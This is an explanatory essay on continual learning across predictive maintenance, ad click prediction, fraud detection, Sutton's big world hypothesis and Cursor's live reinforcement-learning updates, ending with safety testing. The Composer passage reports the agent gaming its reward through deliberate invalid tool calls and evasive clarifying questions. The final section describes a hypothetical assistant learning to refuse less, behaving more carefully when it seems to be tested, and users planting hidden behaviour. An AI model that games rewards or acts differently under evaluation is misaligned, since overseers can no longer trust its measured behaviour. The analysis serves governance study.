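### Twenty-five product configurations in five years

In *predictive maintenance*, a factory uses sensor readings to estimate when a part will fail, so that staff can replace it shortly before. Feuerriegel studied this at Bosch, with data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Earlier configurations stayed in production as new ones arrived, roughly one every two and a half months if they were evenly spaced.

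Suppose a new product uses harder steel, so a healthy cutting tool now vibrates as much as a worn one did before. The model's task is still to detect worn tools, but the same vibration no longer means that a tool is worn. A frozen model will raise false alarms. If engineers then train it only on the new product, it may start to miss worn tools on the old one because of catastrophic forgetting.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) defines two standard measures of how well a model copes with this. The invented figures below are for a model that learns three products in turn.

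| Stage | Accuracy on product A | Accuracy on product B | Accuracy on product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 90% | | |
| After training on B | 84% | 92% | |
| After training on C | 78% | 88% | 91% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, about 86%. *Backward transfer* compares the last row with the accuracy on each earlier product just after the model learned it:

[(78 − 90) + (88 − 92)]/2 = −8 points

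A negative backward transfer score means that the model has forgotten something. Engineers need both measures because a frozen model forgets nothing and so scores zero on backward transfer, however badly it does on new products.

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to keep some old examples and mix them into the new training, which is called *replay*. A second network can also generate imitations of old examples to mix in. Other methods store no examples and instead limit how training changes the network's weights, for instance by penalising changes to those that mattered most for earlier products. This protects old knowledge but slows the learning of new products.

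Janetzky and colleagues propose a less obvious method, called ReCL, which recovers old training data from the network itself. For certain kinds of network, training ends near a point where

*weights* ≈ *λ*₁*g*₁ + *λ*₂*g*₂ + …

Each *g* describes how a small change in each weight would affect the network's output for one training example, and each *λ* sets how much that example counts. ReCL starts with random data points and adjusts them until the right-hand side is close to the actual weights. The adjusted points resemble the old examples, and ReCL mixes them with the new data for the next round of training.

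The 2024 experiments used standard image datasets. In a later version of the work, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) also tested ReCL on data from precision machining at Bosch and reported large gains. They say a factory may be unable to store its old data because of the volume, governance rules or the limits of its computer systems. ReCL helps with the volume, but a company that has to delete data under governance rules should be wary of a method that can rebuild that data from the model.

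### What the 40% saving is measured against

For the study of 25 configurations, Feuerriegel combined continual learning methods with *robust optimisation*, which looks for a maintenance plan that still works reasonably well if the predictions are somewhat wrong. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the baselines, which included four families of simpler methods:

- Fine-tuning keeps training the same model on the newest data, so it learns the new configuration but tends to forget the old ones.
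- Domain adaptation tries to make what a model learned from one configuration work on another. It usually concentrates on the new one and does nothing in particular to protect the rest.
- Online learning updates the model as each batch of readings arrives. It follows recent conditions closely, and can forget for the same reason.
- Configuration-specific models can't forget, since each has its own weights. But each also starts without the others' experience, and the factory has to maintain 25 of them.

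A 40% saving can come from a small gain in accuracy. Suppose that 100 parts wear out each month, that a planned replacement costs $400 and that a breakdown costs $20,000. The factory pays $236,000 a month if its model catches 90 of the worn parts, and $138,000, or 41.5% less, if it catches 95. A factory with cheaper breakdowns might save much less with the same model.

Feuerriegel assumes that the factory can't keep all its sensor data, and doesn't list retraining on the complete record among the baselines. That is reasonable for Bosch, but a firm that could store its data and retrain periodically would need that comparison, and couldn't tell from the 40% figure how much continual learning would save, if anything.

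Some evidence suggests that retraining on all the data would work well. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) predicted battery wear using cells from three manufacturing batches. Training on all three together was strictly better than training on them one after another. However, the batches had the same chemistry and format, so what a model learned from one didn't conflict with what it learned from another. According to the paper, continual learning should be more useful where chemistries or operating conditions differ. Bosch's configurations may differ in a similar way.

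The main drawback of retraining on everything is that each round takes more computation as the record grows. If each configuration produces one unit of data, and the firm retrains on the full record whenever a new configuration arrives, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 units over the five years. Training on each configuration only once takes 25 units. Keeping a tenth of the old data and replaying it each time takes 55 units.

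A factory can also limit storage costs by keeping only a sample of its sensor readings. Suppose a vibration sensor takes 50,000 readings a second at two bytes each, or about 3.2 terabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year's readings from 10,000 such sensors would cost around $630,000 a month. Storing a tenth of the readings would cost $63,000 a month, and a factory could probably keep a far smaller sample without losing much, since most readings come from healthy machines and look alike. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a system for industrial sensor data that learns from new data while replaying selected parts of the old. A firm with some storage should also compare continual learning with this kind of retraining.

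Some factory inspection systems avoid forgetting by leaving most of the model unchanged. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compared methods for spotting defective products in photographs. One method, DINOSaur, freezes its main image-processing network. It forgot nothing on two sets of defect images and almost nothing under simulated drift. Another method, PatchCore, which replays old examples, got slightly better at earlier images after training on ones with shifted colours or blur. Real drift may be harder to handle than simulated drift. *InCLAD* (2026), another benchmark for factory inspection, warns that public datasets only partly reflect how real production lines vary over time.

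The Bosch study shows that training a model on new data without the old data is hard, and that methods designed to prevent forgetting are worth money. It doesn't show that a model must learn while it is in use. A factory with a new configuration every two or three months has time to update its model, test it on every product still in production, and freeze it until the next configuration arrives. That would be periodic retraining, even though the training method comes from research on continual learning.

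### Click prediction and the price of a stale model

An advertising platform that charges per click has to predict how likely each user is to click on each advertisement, because it earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks. Advertisements, users' interests and the news all change within days.

For *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), the company's engineers trained models on one day of data and tested them on each of the next six days. Predictions became steadily worse, and the engineers concluded that retraining daily instead of weekly would reduce the error by about 1%. They measured error by the probability a model gave to what users then did, compared with always predicting the average click rate.

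Facebook's engineers proposed updating the two parts of their system on different schedules. A set of decision trees, which was slow to train, could be retrained every day or two, while a simpler model that combined the trees' outputs could learn from clicks in nearly real time. Click prediction therefore had a form of learning after release years before people debated whether chatbots needed it. This was practical because users label the data by clicking or not.

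A platform with a week-old model and a 1% larger error could still have sold advertisements, but less profitably. Every improvement in prediction can bring in more money, so there is no natural point at which an advertising model is good enough. At Facebook's scale, a very small improvement pays for a lot of retraining.

The table applies the first section's cost model, in which the cheapest retraining interval is √(2*K*/(*v·d*)), to a factory and an advertising platform. The figures are invented, except for the platform's drift of 0.2 points a day, which roughly matches Facebook's result if one point stands for 1% more error.

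| Case | Drift (*d*) | Value of a point (*v*) | Cost of retraining (*K*) | Cheapest interval | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 0.5 points a month | $3,000 a month | $27,000 | 6 months | $9,000 |
| Advertising platform | 6 points a month | $300,000 a month | $1,000 | 1 day | $60,000 |

Drift is twelve times as fast on the platform, but the best retraining interval is about 180 times shorter. Most of the difference arises because each point is worth a lot and retraining is cheap, since the platform has already automated it. Retraining weekly would lose the platform about $214,000 a month, and retraining daily saves more than $150,000 of that. Learning continuously could save at most the remaining $60,000, before counting its own costs.

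The factory's average accuracy also understates how much worse the model performs on new products. If the model is 20 points less accurate on a new configuration that makes up 4% of production, the average falls by only 0.8 points, but the people running that line can't use the model. The factory should therefore retrain when a new product arrives instead of waiting for the six months to pass. Until it has enough data from the new product, it could go back to replacing parts on a fixed schedule on that line.

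### Drift and opponents who adapt

Some drift happens regardless of what the model predicts. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) deals with one such case, a model that predicts the difference in gas pressure across an air preheater at a 660-megawatt power plant. The plant's engineers can measure how fast the model's accuracy falls and plan updates around that. They may need to retrain only the last layer of the network on a small amount of new data.

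Criminals who steal card details adapt to the bank's fraud model. When the bank blocks their payments, they change the amount, the shop or the time of day until one gets through, and then they repeat it. A better model gives them more reason to look for its gaps, so the bank can't use historical data to estimate how fast the model's accuracy will decline and assume that rate is fixed. A frozen model makes their search easier because a type of payment that gets through today will still get through tomorrow.

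A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose that criminals try 200 new variations a day and the model stops 99.9% of them. They will find a gap after five days on average. Let *λ* be the average number of gaps they find per day, here 0.2, and let the bank retrain every *T* days. If each new version closes the known gaps but leaves as many undiscovered ones, the share of time during which criminals have a working method is

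1 − (1 − *e*^(−*λT*))/(*λT*)

| Time between versions | Model stops 99.9% of variations | Model stops 99.99% of variations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 83% | 25% |
| 7 days | 46% | 7% |
| 1 day | 9% | 1% |

The result depends only on *λT*, so a model with a tenth as many gaps can go ten times as long between versions. Better training before release can therefore partly replace faster learning afterwards, even against opponents who adapt. But if a bank retrained its model once a month, criminals would have a working method most of the time, even though the model stopped 99.9% of their attempts.

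The table assumes that the bank learns about a fraud immediately, but it may find out only when a customer disputes the payment weeks later. Until then, a continually learning model can't learn from the fraud either. Once someone notices the pattern, the bank can often write a rule to block it the same day, just as a support agent can follow a new refund policy without retraining.

Opponents can also exploit the learning. A criminal who knows that a model updates on recent payments can make hundreds of small, harmless purchases from a new shop until the model rates the shop as safe, and then charge stolen cards there. The bank can guard against this by testing each update on known frauds before using it. This testing delays updates, so learning as fast as possible is probably not the safest approach.

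The bank also needs to keep catching old frauds, because criminals can go back to them. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) studied a related problem, spotting intrusions in computer network traffic, by training detectors on a sequence of datasets and measuring how much their performance on the earlier ones fell. When training continued on only the newest data, forgetting reached 46.7 in one scenario for one type of detector and 39.9 for another, where zero means that nothing was lost. Replaying old examples or training on the accumulated record usually reduced forgetting substantially. However, the attackers in these datasets couldn't respond to the detectors, so the experiment is little help in judging how well a model would keep up with a live opponent.

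### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that every model faces some version of this problem. Their *big world hypothesis* is that any learner can only approximate the world, because the world is so much more complex than the learner. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab, Sutton argues that a learner should therefore tune its approximation to the part of the world it is in, and adjust it after moving to another. Both men have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because Oak Lab is trying to build agents that learn this way.

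Suppose a platform has a million advertisements but shows only a thousand on any day, and a model can store what it knows about only a thousand. If the model always stores the same thousand, most of what it stores will soon be useless, because the platform will be showing other advertisements. A model that replaces old entries with new ones can do well every day with the same storage. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the skill this requires as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. Bosch has a similar problem with its sensor data.

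A larger model could store all million advertisements and stop replacing them. The hypothesis implies that no model, however large, could store the whole world this way. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this by treating the learner as part of its environment. The environment then always has more capacity than the learner, since it contains the learner and everything else. Sutton makes a similar point informally when he says that the world contains many other minds.

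Sutton doubts that developers can cover much more of the world in advance by training on simulations, because he thinks a simulation leaves out almost everything, including what other people are thinking and how a particular robot's motors wear down. When the interviewer points out that newer self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulators, Javed asks how many engineers it took to build those simulators and correct them against real roads. He would prefer the agent to build and correct its own model of the world.

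This is a good argument about cost, similar to Patel's objection to training a separate classifier for every laboratory. But the self-driving example also shows that a team of engineers can make the corrections, and that some customers will find the result good enough to pay for.

The hypothesis is convincing as a claim about the best possible performance. If a model has limited capacity and keeps moving into new parts of a larger world, a version that adapts well can do better than any frozen one. But a buyer wants to know whether the frozen model is good enough. Suppose a company needs 97% of its invoices sorted correctly, and a frozen model manages 98% while a learning one would reach 99.5%. The learning model is better, as the hypothesis predicts, but the company may still buy the frozen one because it is cheaper and easier to test. Sorting one company's invoices may also be a small enough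 task to fit within a model's limited capacity.

The hypothesis matters more to buyers when people are working against the model. Fraudsters look for cases the model handles badly, so even a small gap between the frozen model and the best possible one can become expensive.

The hypothesis also leaves open how often a model should change. A click predictor that engineers retrain every night and a maintenance model that they update for each new product both track a changing world. Sutton would like the learning to happen inside the agent, without engineers, and the worn robot motors are probably his best commercial example. Each robot wears differently, so a thousand robots can't share the cost of one update the way a thousand users of the same software can. If the monthly cost of drift rises by $50 for each month since the last update, and an engineer charges $100 to retrain one robot, the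 cheapest schedule is an update every two months. Drift and retraining then cost $100 a month per robot. If the robot could update and test itself for $1, the cheapest schedule would be every six days, and the total would fall to $10 a month. That would save $90,000 a month across a thousand robots, even if all of them could have kept working well enough with the slower updates.

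## Cursor and the costs of retraining from daily use

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, retrains its models several times a day on how programmers react to its suggestions, while most AI developers release a new model every few months. One model can learn from all these programmers at once because they react to bad code suggestions in much the same way, whereas every robot's motors wear down differently. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). All the figures on how well the retraining works come from Cursor itself.

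### A reward for staying quiet

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next whenever she types a character or moves her cursor. She accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025) in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do. Jain says that a rival, GitHub Copilot, used a separate filter in 2022 that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

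0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training then moves the weights in the direction of

*average of* [*reward* × ∇log(*probability of the suggestion*)]

where the ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make that suggestion more likely. A positive reward makes the suggestion more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The average has to cover suggestions from the current version of the model, because older records show how users reacted to a different one. Cursor therefore had to put each version in front of users before it could calculate the next update. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

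The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users got about as much help as before with many fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 70 to 49.

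### Training a coding agent on its users

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that developers usually train such agents in simulated workplaces, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on live use avoids the need to simulate that person.

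Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and checks that the new version hasn't become worse on a set of coding tests. If it passes, Cursor releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor has not published the exact reward, but its reported results suggest what the reward measures. In tests comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error.

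Measuring such small gains takes a lot of data. If 80% of edits stayed in the codebase before the update, a 2.28% increase would raise the share to 81.8%. To measure that difference to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence, Cursor would need about 47,000 edits from each version. It probably gets that many within a day. A firm whose programmers received 5,000 edits a day from an agent would need 19 days to collect enough for both versions, so a model that learned from that firm alone would improve much more slowly, at least by this method.

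Composer also learned to game its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The same incentive was useful in Tab, where a reward of zero for silence taught the model not to interrupt, but in an agent it discouraged difficult work. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

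Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because users complain and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This safeguard works for faults that users dislike or that Cursor already monitors.

### What live training leaves out

Cursor updates one shared model for all its customers. If a programmer keeps rejecting suggestions because her team names variables in an unusual way, the training averages her rejections with everyone else's, and the next version will probably make the same suggestions. Jackson and colleagues said they were still only exploring versions for particular organisations. This kind of training would not give Patel the podcast editor he wants, because it would mostly teach the model what podcasters have in common.

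Cursor's approach is also a borderline case of continual learning. Use after release makes lasting changes to the weights, but each version stays fixed while people use it, and Cursor tests the next version before releasing it. Periodic retraining on a five-hour schedule describes the approach at least as well.

Live use can't replace ordinary training either. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that a model must already be good before this method can improve it, because programmers won't use a bad one, so it would get no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, adds that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. If 12 of 16 succeed, the average score is 0.75, so the training can assign 0.25 to each success and −0.75 to each failure. A live user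 gives the model only one attempt, and a single success might mean only that the task was easy.

Cursor's later releases fit this account. In *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), Cursor attributes the model's improvement to larger-scale training, new methods and more complex simulated tasks, and says it trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. About seven weeks later, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor says it trained that model with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Developers can therefore also learn from users' work by saving it and using it to train the next ordinary release.

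### The cost of changing providers

In his August 2026 predictions, Patel expects continual learning to make customers much less willing to change providers. He can now start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Engadget reports that Cursor still offers models from Anthropic and Google. Cursor's live training of Composer hasn't made switching harder, because the model has learned little that is useful to only one customer.

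Leaving a model that had learned a firm's ways would be more like firing an employee with months of experience and training a new one. Suppose such a model saves a firm $40,000 a month. A rival's equally capable model would save $25,000 at first and catch up steadily over six months. Switching would then cost the firm

½ × $15,000 × 6 = $45,000

If the firm plans two years ahead, its provider can charge up to $1,875 a month more than the rival before the firm gains by leaving. The rival could still win the firm with a $45,000 discount, so the cost of switching would protect the provider's profits without preventing competition.

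Patel thinks companies will try to avoid this kind of lock-in but may accept it if the alternative is a model that doesn't improve. He also expects developers to subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

A firm could reduce its dependence on a provider by keeping its own record of instructions, corrections and finished work. If training on that record before the switch let a rival provider halve both the initial gap and the time needed to close it, the cost of switching would fall by three-quarters, to $11,250. The right to keep and reuse the record may therefore matter more to the firm than owning a copy of the weights, which another provider's model probably couldn't use.

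### Why separate weights are expensive to run

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the calculation for a single text. Once the chip has the weights, it can use them for many customers' texts at the same time, so providers process requests in batches. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only with more than 2,400 texts in progress at once. With fewer, some of the chip's computing power goes unused.

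Separate weights for each customer break up these batches. A rough formula for the cost per token, compared with a full batch, is

*relative cost* = 2,400 × *s*/*n*

where *n* is the number of texts in progress and *s* is the share of the model's weights that the chip has to fetch. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so *s* is about 5.5% for a single text. Different tokens need different weights, so a large batch uses nearly all of them. The last column of the table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens in a full batch, and a user whose model writes 200,000 tokens on each of 250 working days.

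| Texts in progress (*n*) | Share of weights fetched (*s*) | Cost per token, relative to a full batch | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 132 times | $6,600 |
| 100 | Nearly all | 24 times | $1,200 |
| 1,000 | All | 2.4 times | $120 |
| 2,400 | All | 1 | $50 |

The first row is consistent with Patel's estimate that a single user might face a penalty of 100 times or more. He concludes that separate weights strongly favour large organisations, whose employees and agents can fill a batch by themselves.

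Even so, $6,600 a year is small compared with a professional's salary. The larger cost may be idle time. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, so a private copy would occupy a whole group of chips even when no one was using it. If a provider reserved eight chips at $3 an hour each for 2,000 working hours, that would cost $48,000, which an employer might pay to replace a senior engineer but probably not a podcast editor.

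Low-rank adapters would avoid most of this cost. Suppose that one of the model's weight matrices, *W*, has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. The adapter for customer *i* consists of two thin matrices, *B*ᵢ with *r* columns and *A*ᵢ with *r* rows, and the customised model uses *W* + *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ in place of *W*. For an input *x*,

(*W* + *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ)*x* = *Wx* + *B*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ*x*)

The chip can calculate *Wx* for every customer in one batch and then add each customer's correction. *W* has 64 million weights. If *r* is 4, the adapter has 64,000, or 0.1% as many, and if *r* is 40, it has 1% as many.

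The corrections still take some time, because the chip has to fetch every adapter in the batch. With *k* different adapters, each a fraction *a* of the model's size, it fetches about 1 + *ka* times as many weights as for a shared model. If each of 2,400 users has an adapter of 1%, the chip fetches 25 times as many weights. Adapters of 0.1% would reduce this to 3.4 times. If 24 teams with 100 texts each share adapters of 1%, it fetches only 1.24 times as many. Personal adapters therefore have to be very small to limit the extra fetching, while a team's adapter can be larger.

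The start-up Engram trains adapters for teams and works with companies including Notion and Microsoft. Engram's co-founder Dan Biderman claims in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that a model trained on a team's knowledge can use up to 100 times fewer tokens, since it doesn't have to reread the same documents. He is selling the product, so he probably has the most favourable cases in mind. But even a tenfold saving would easily cover the extra cost of running a team's adapter, though not necessarily the cost of training it.

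Patel limits his warning about serving costs to the case where adapters can't hold what a worker learns about a company. An adapter could probably hold a supplier's delivery times. It is less clear that it could hold the judgement an editor has after six months on the job, or keep learning for years without losing what it learned earlier.

### Whether the first to deploy would pull ahead

If models learn mainly from use, the developer with the best model attracts the most useful work to learn from. Patel therefore expects developers to release their best models sooner. He says Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June. With continual learning, a developer that waited four months would miss four months of learning from customers, and a rival with a slightly worse model could catch up in that time.

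This could make a fixed model unacceptable to buyers even though it worked as well as ever. Suppose that a rival's model gains *g* points of quality a month from use, while the fixed model catches up only when its developer releases a new version every *T* months. Just before a release, the fixed model is *g·T* points behind. If buyers value each point at *v* dollars a month, its developer has to charge at least

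*v·g·T*

dollars a month less than the rival to keep them. With *v* at $5 per user and a release every three months, a gain of one point a month requires a discount of $15, and a gain of ten points requires $150. A developer that charges $100 a month could survive the first but not the second. It could respond by releasing new versions more often, as Cursor does, without giving each customer a model that learns separately.

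The gains Cursor has published are small, though it doesn't say how long they took. Patel also argued in December 2025 that the first model to learn continually would not pull far ahead of its rivals. He expected each additional copy at work to add less benefit than the last, perhaps following a power law. If errors fell in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, a model with twice as many copies as its rival would make 7% fewer errors, and one with ten times as many would make 21% fewer.

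He also expected rivals to work out the method soon after seeing it in use. Competition had become fiercer despite earlier predictions that chat users' engagement and synthetic data would create similar runaway advantages.

The earlier essay is consistent with his prediction about switching costs. What a model learns about one client stays just as useful to that client no matter how many copies work elsewhere, so the client would still be reluctant to start again with another provider. Continual learning may therefore help developers keep customers more than it helps any one developer build a much better model than the others.

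Developers could first offer something like a very long context window that works reliably to the end, and call it continual learning. That would help a model remember a project, but it would not necessarily teach it an unusual skill the job requires, which might take reinforcement learning on that work. In that case, the extra revenue could be modest. Patel expected developers to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought it might take another five to ten years for models to learn as well as people do.

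### Safety tests that go out of date

A developer that updates a model every five hours can release as many as 67 versions in two weeks. If an outside evaluator needs two weeks to test one version, users will already have a later one when the results come out. Cursor runs its own tests on each version of Composer, but Jackson and colleagues describe them as a check that the model hasn't become worse at its work. They don't describe a separate test of whether each version has become easier to misuse.

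The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain how this could go wrong. CodeBot might learn how to exploit software vulnerabilities from legitimate discussions with security researchers. It might also learn to refuse less. Suppose that 1,000 users object when CodeBot refuses to help them break into a computer system, and that 990 of them are professionals testing their own company's security while the other ten are attackers. If CodeBot gives in, all 1,000 are satisfied. A reward based on satisfaction then counts every answer as a success, and no user complains in a way that would alert Cursor to a fault.

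Such a change is hard to undo selectively. A developer can delete a harmful document from a model's notes, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful habit from the weights. The model's trained refusals are also stored in the same weights as everything it learns later. A developer could restore an earlier version but would lose anything useful the model had learned since.

More frequent testing would help, but CodeBot might learn from the tests too, and become more careful whenever a conversation looked like a test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may change from the version evaluators tested before it must be evaluated again, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. Regulators already ask for something similar when makers update medical software. Another suggestion is to separate the parts of the model responsible for safe behaviour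 from the parts that learn, though none of these ideas is fully developed.

Patel would replace the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. With a new version every five hours, up to 144 could appear between monthly inspections, so developers would still need quick automatic tests for each one. He also warns that if a model combines what it learns from different users, a malicious user could try to plant hidden behaviour that affects all the other users.

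Amodei has suggested avoiding the problem. In a February 2026 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said that fixed weights had made it easier to keep AI agents aligned with human values, because every copy is in effect the same person. He doubted that continual learning was necessary, and said that perhaps developers could make AI systems safe "by not having them do continual learning". But he told Patel the same month that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

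These positions are compatible if Anthropic wants to have the technology available before deciding whether to use it. But a company that held back alone could lose customers to one that didn't. Amodei raised the idea of holding back in connection with international treaties. He remained sceptical about treaties in general, but thought an agreement not to pursue one technical path at least wasn't "dead on arrival".

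Such an agreement would need a rule for products like Composer, whose weights stay fixed for only a few hours. The rule could set a minimum time between versions, long enough for independent tests. If a model gained one point of quality a month from use, a one-month minimum would leave users half a point behind on average, plus whatever the model would have gained during the tests. That lag would matter little for most office work, but a fraud detection model would need an exception, because criminals can find and exploit a gap within a month.
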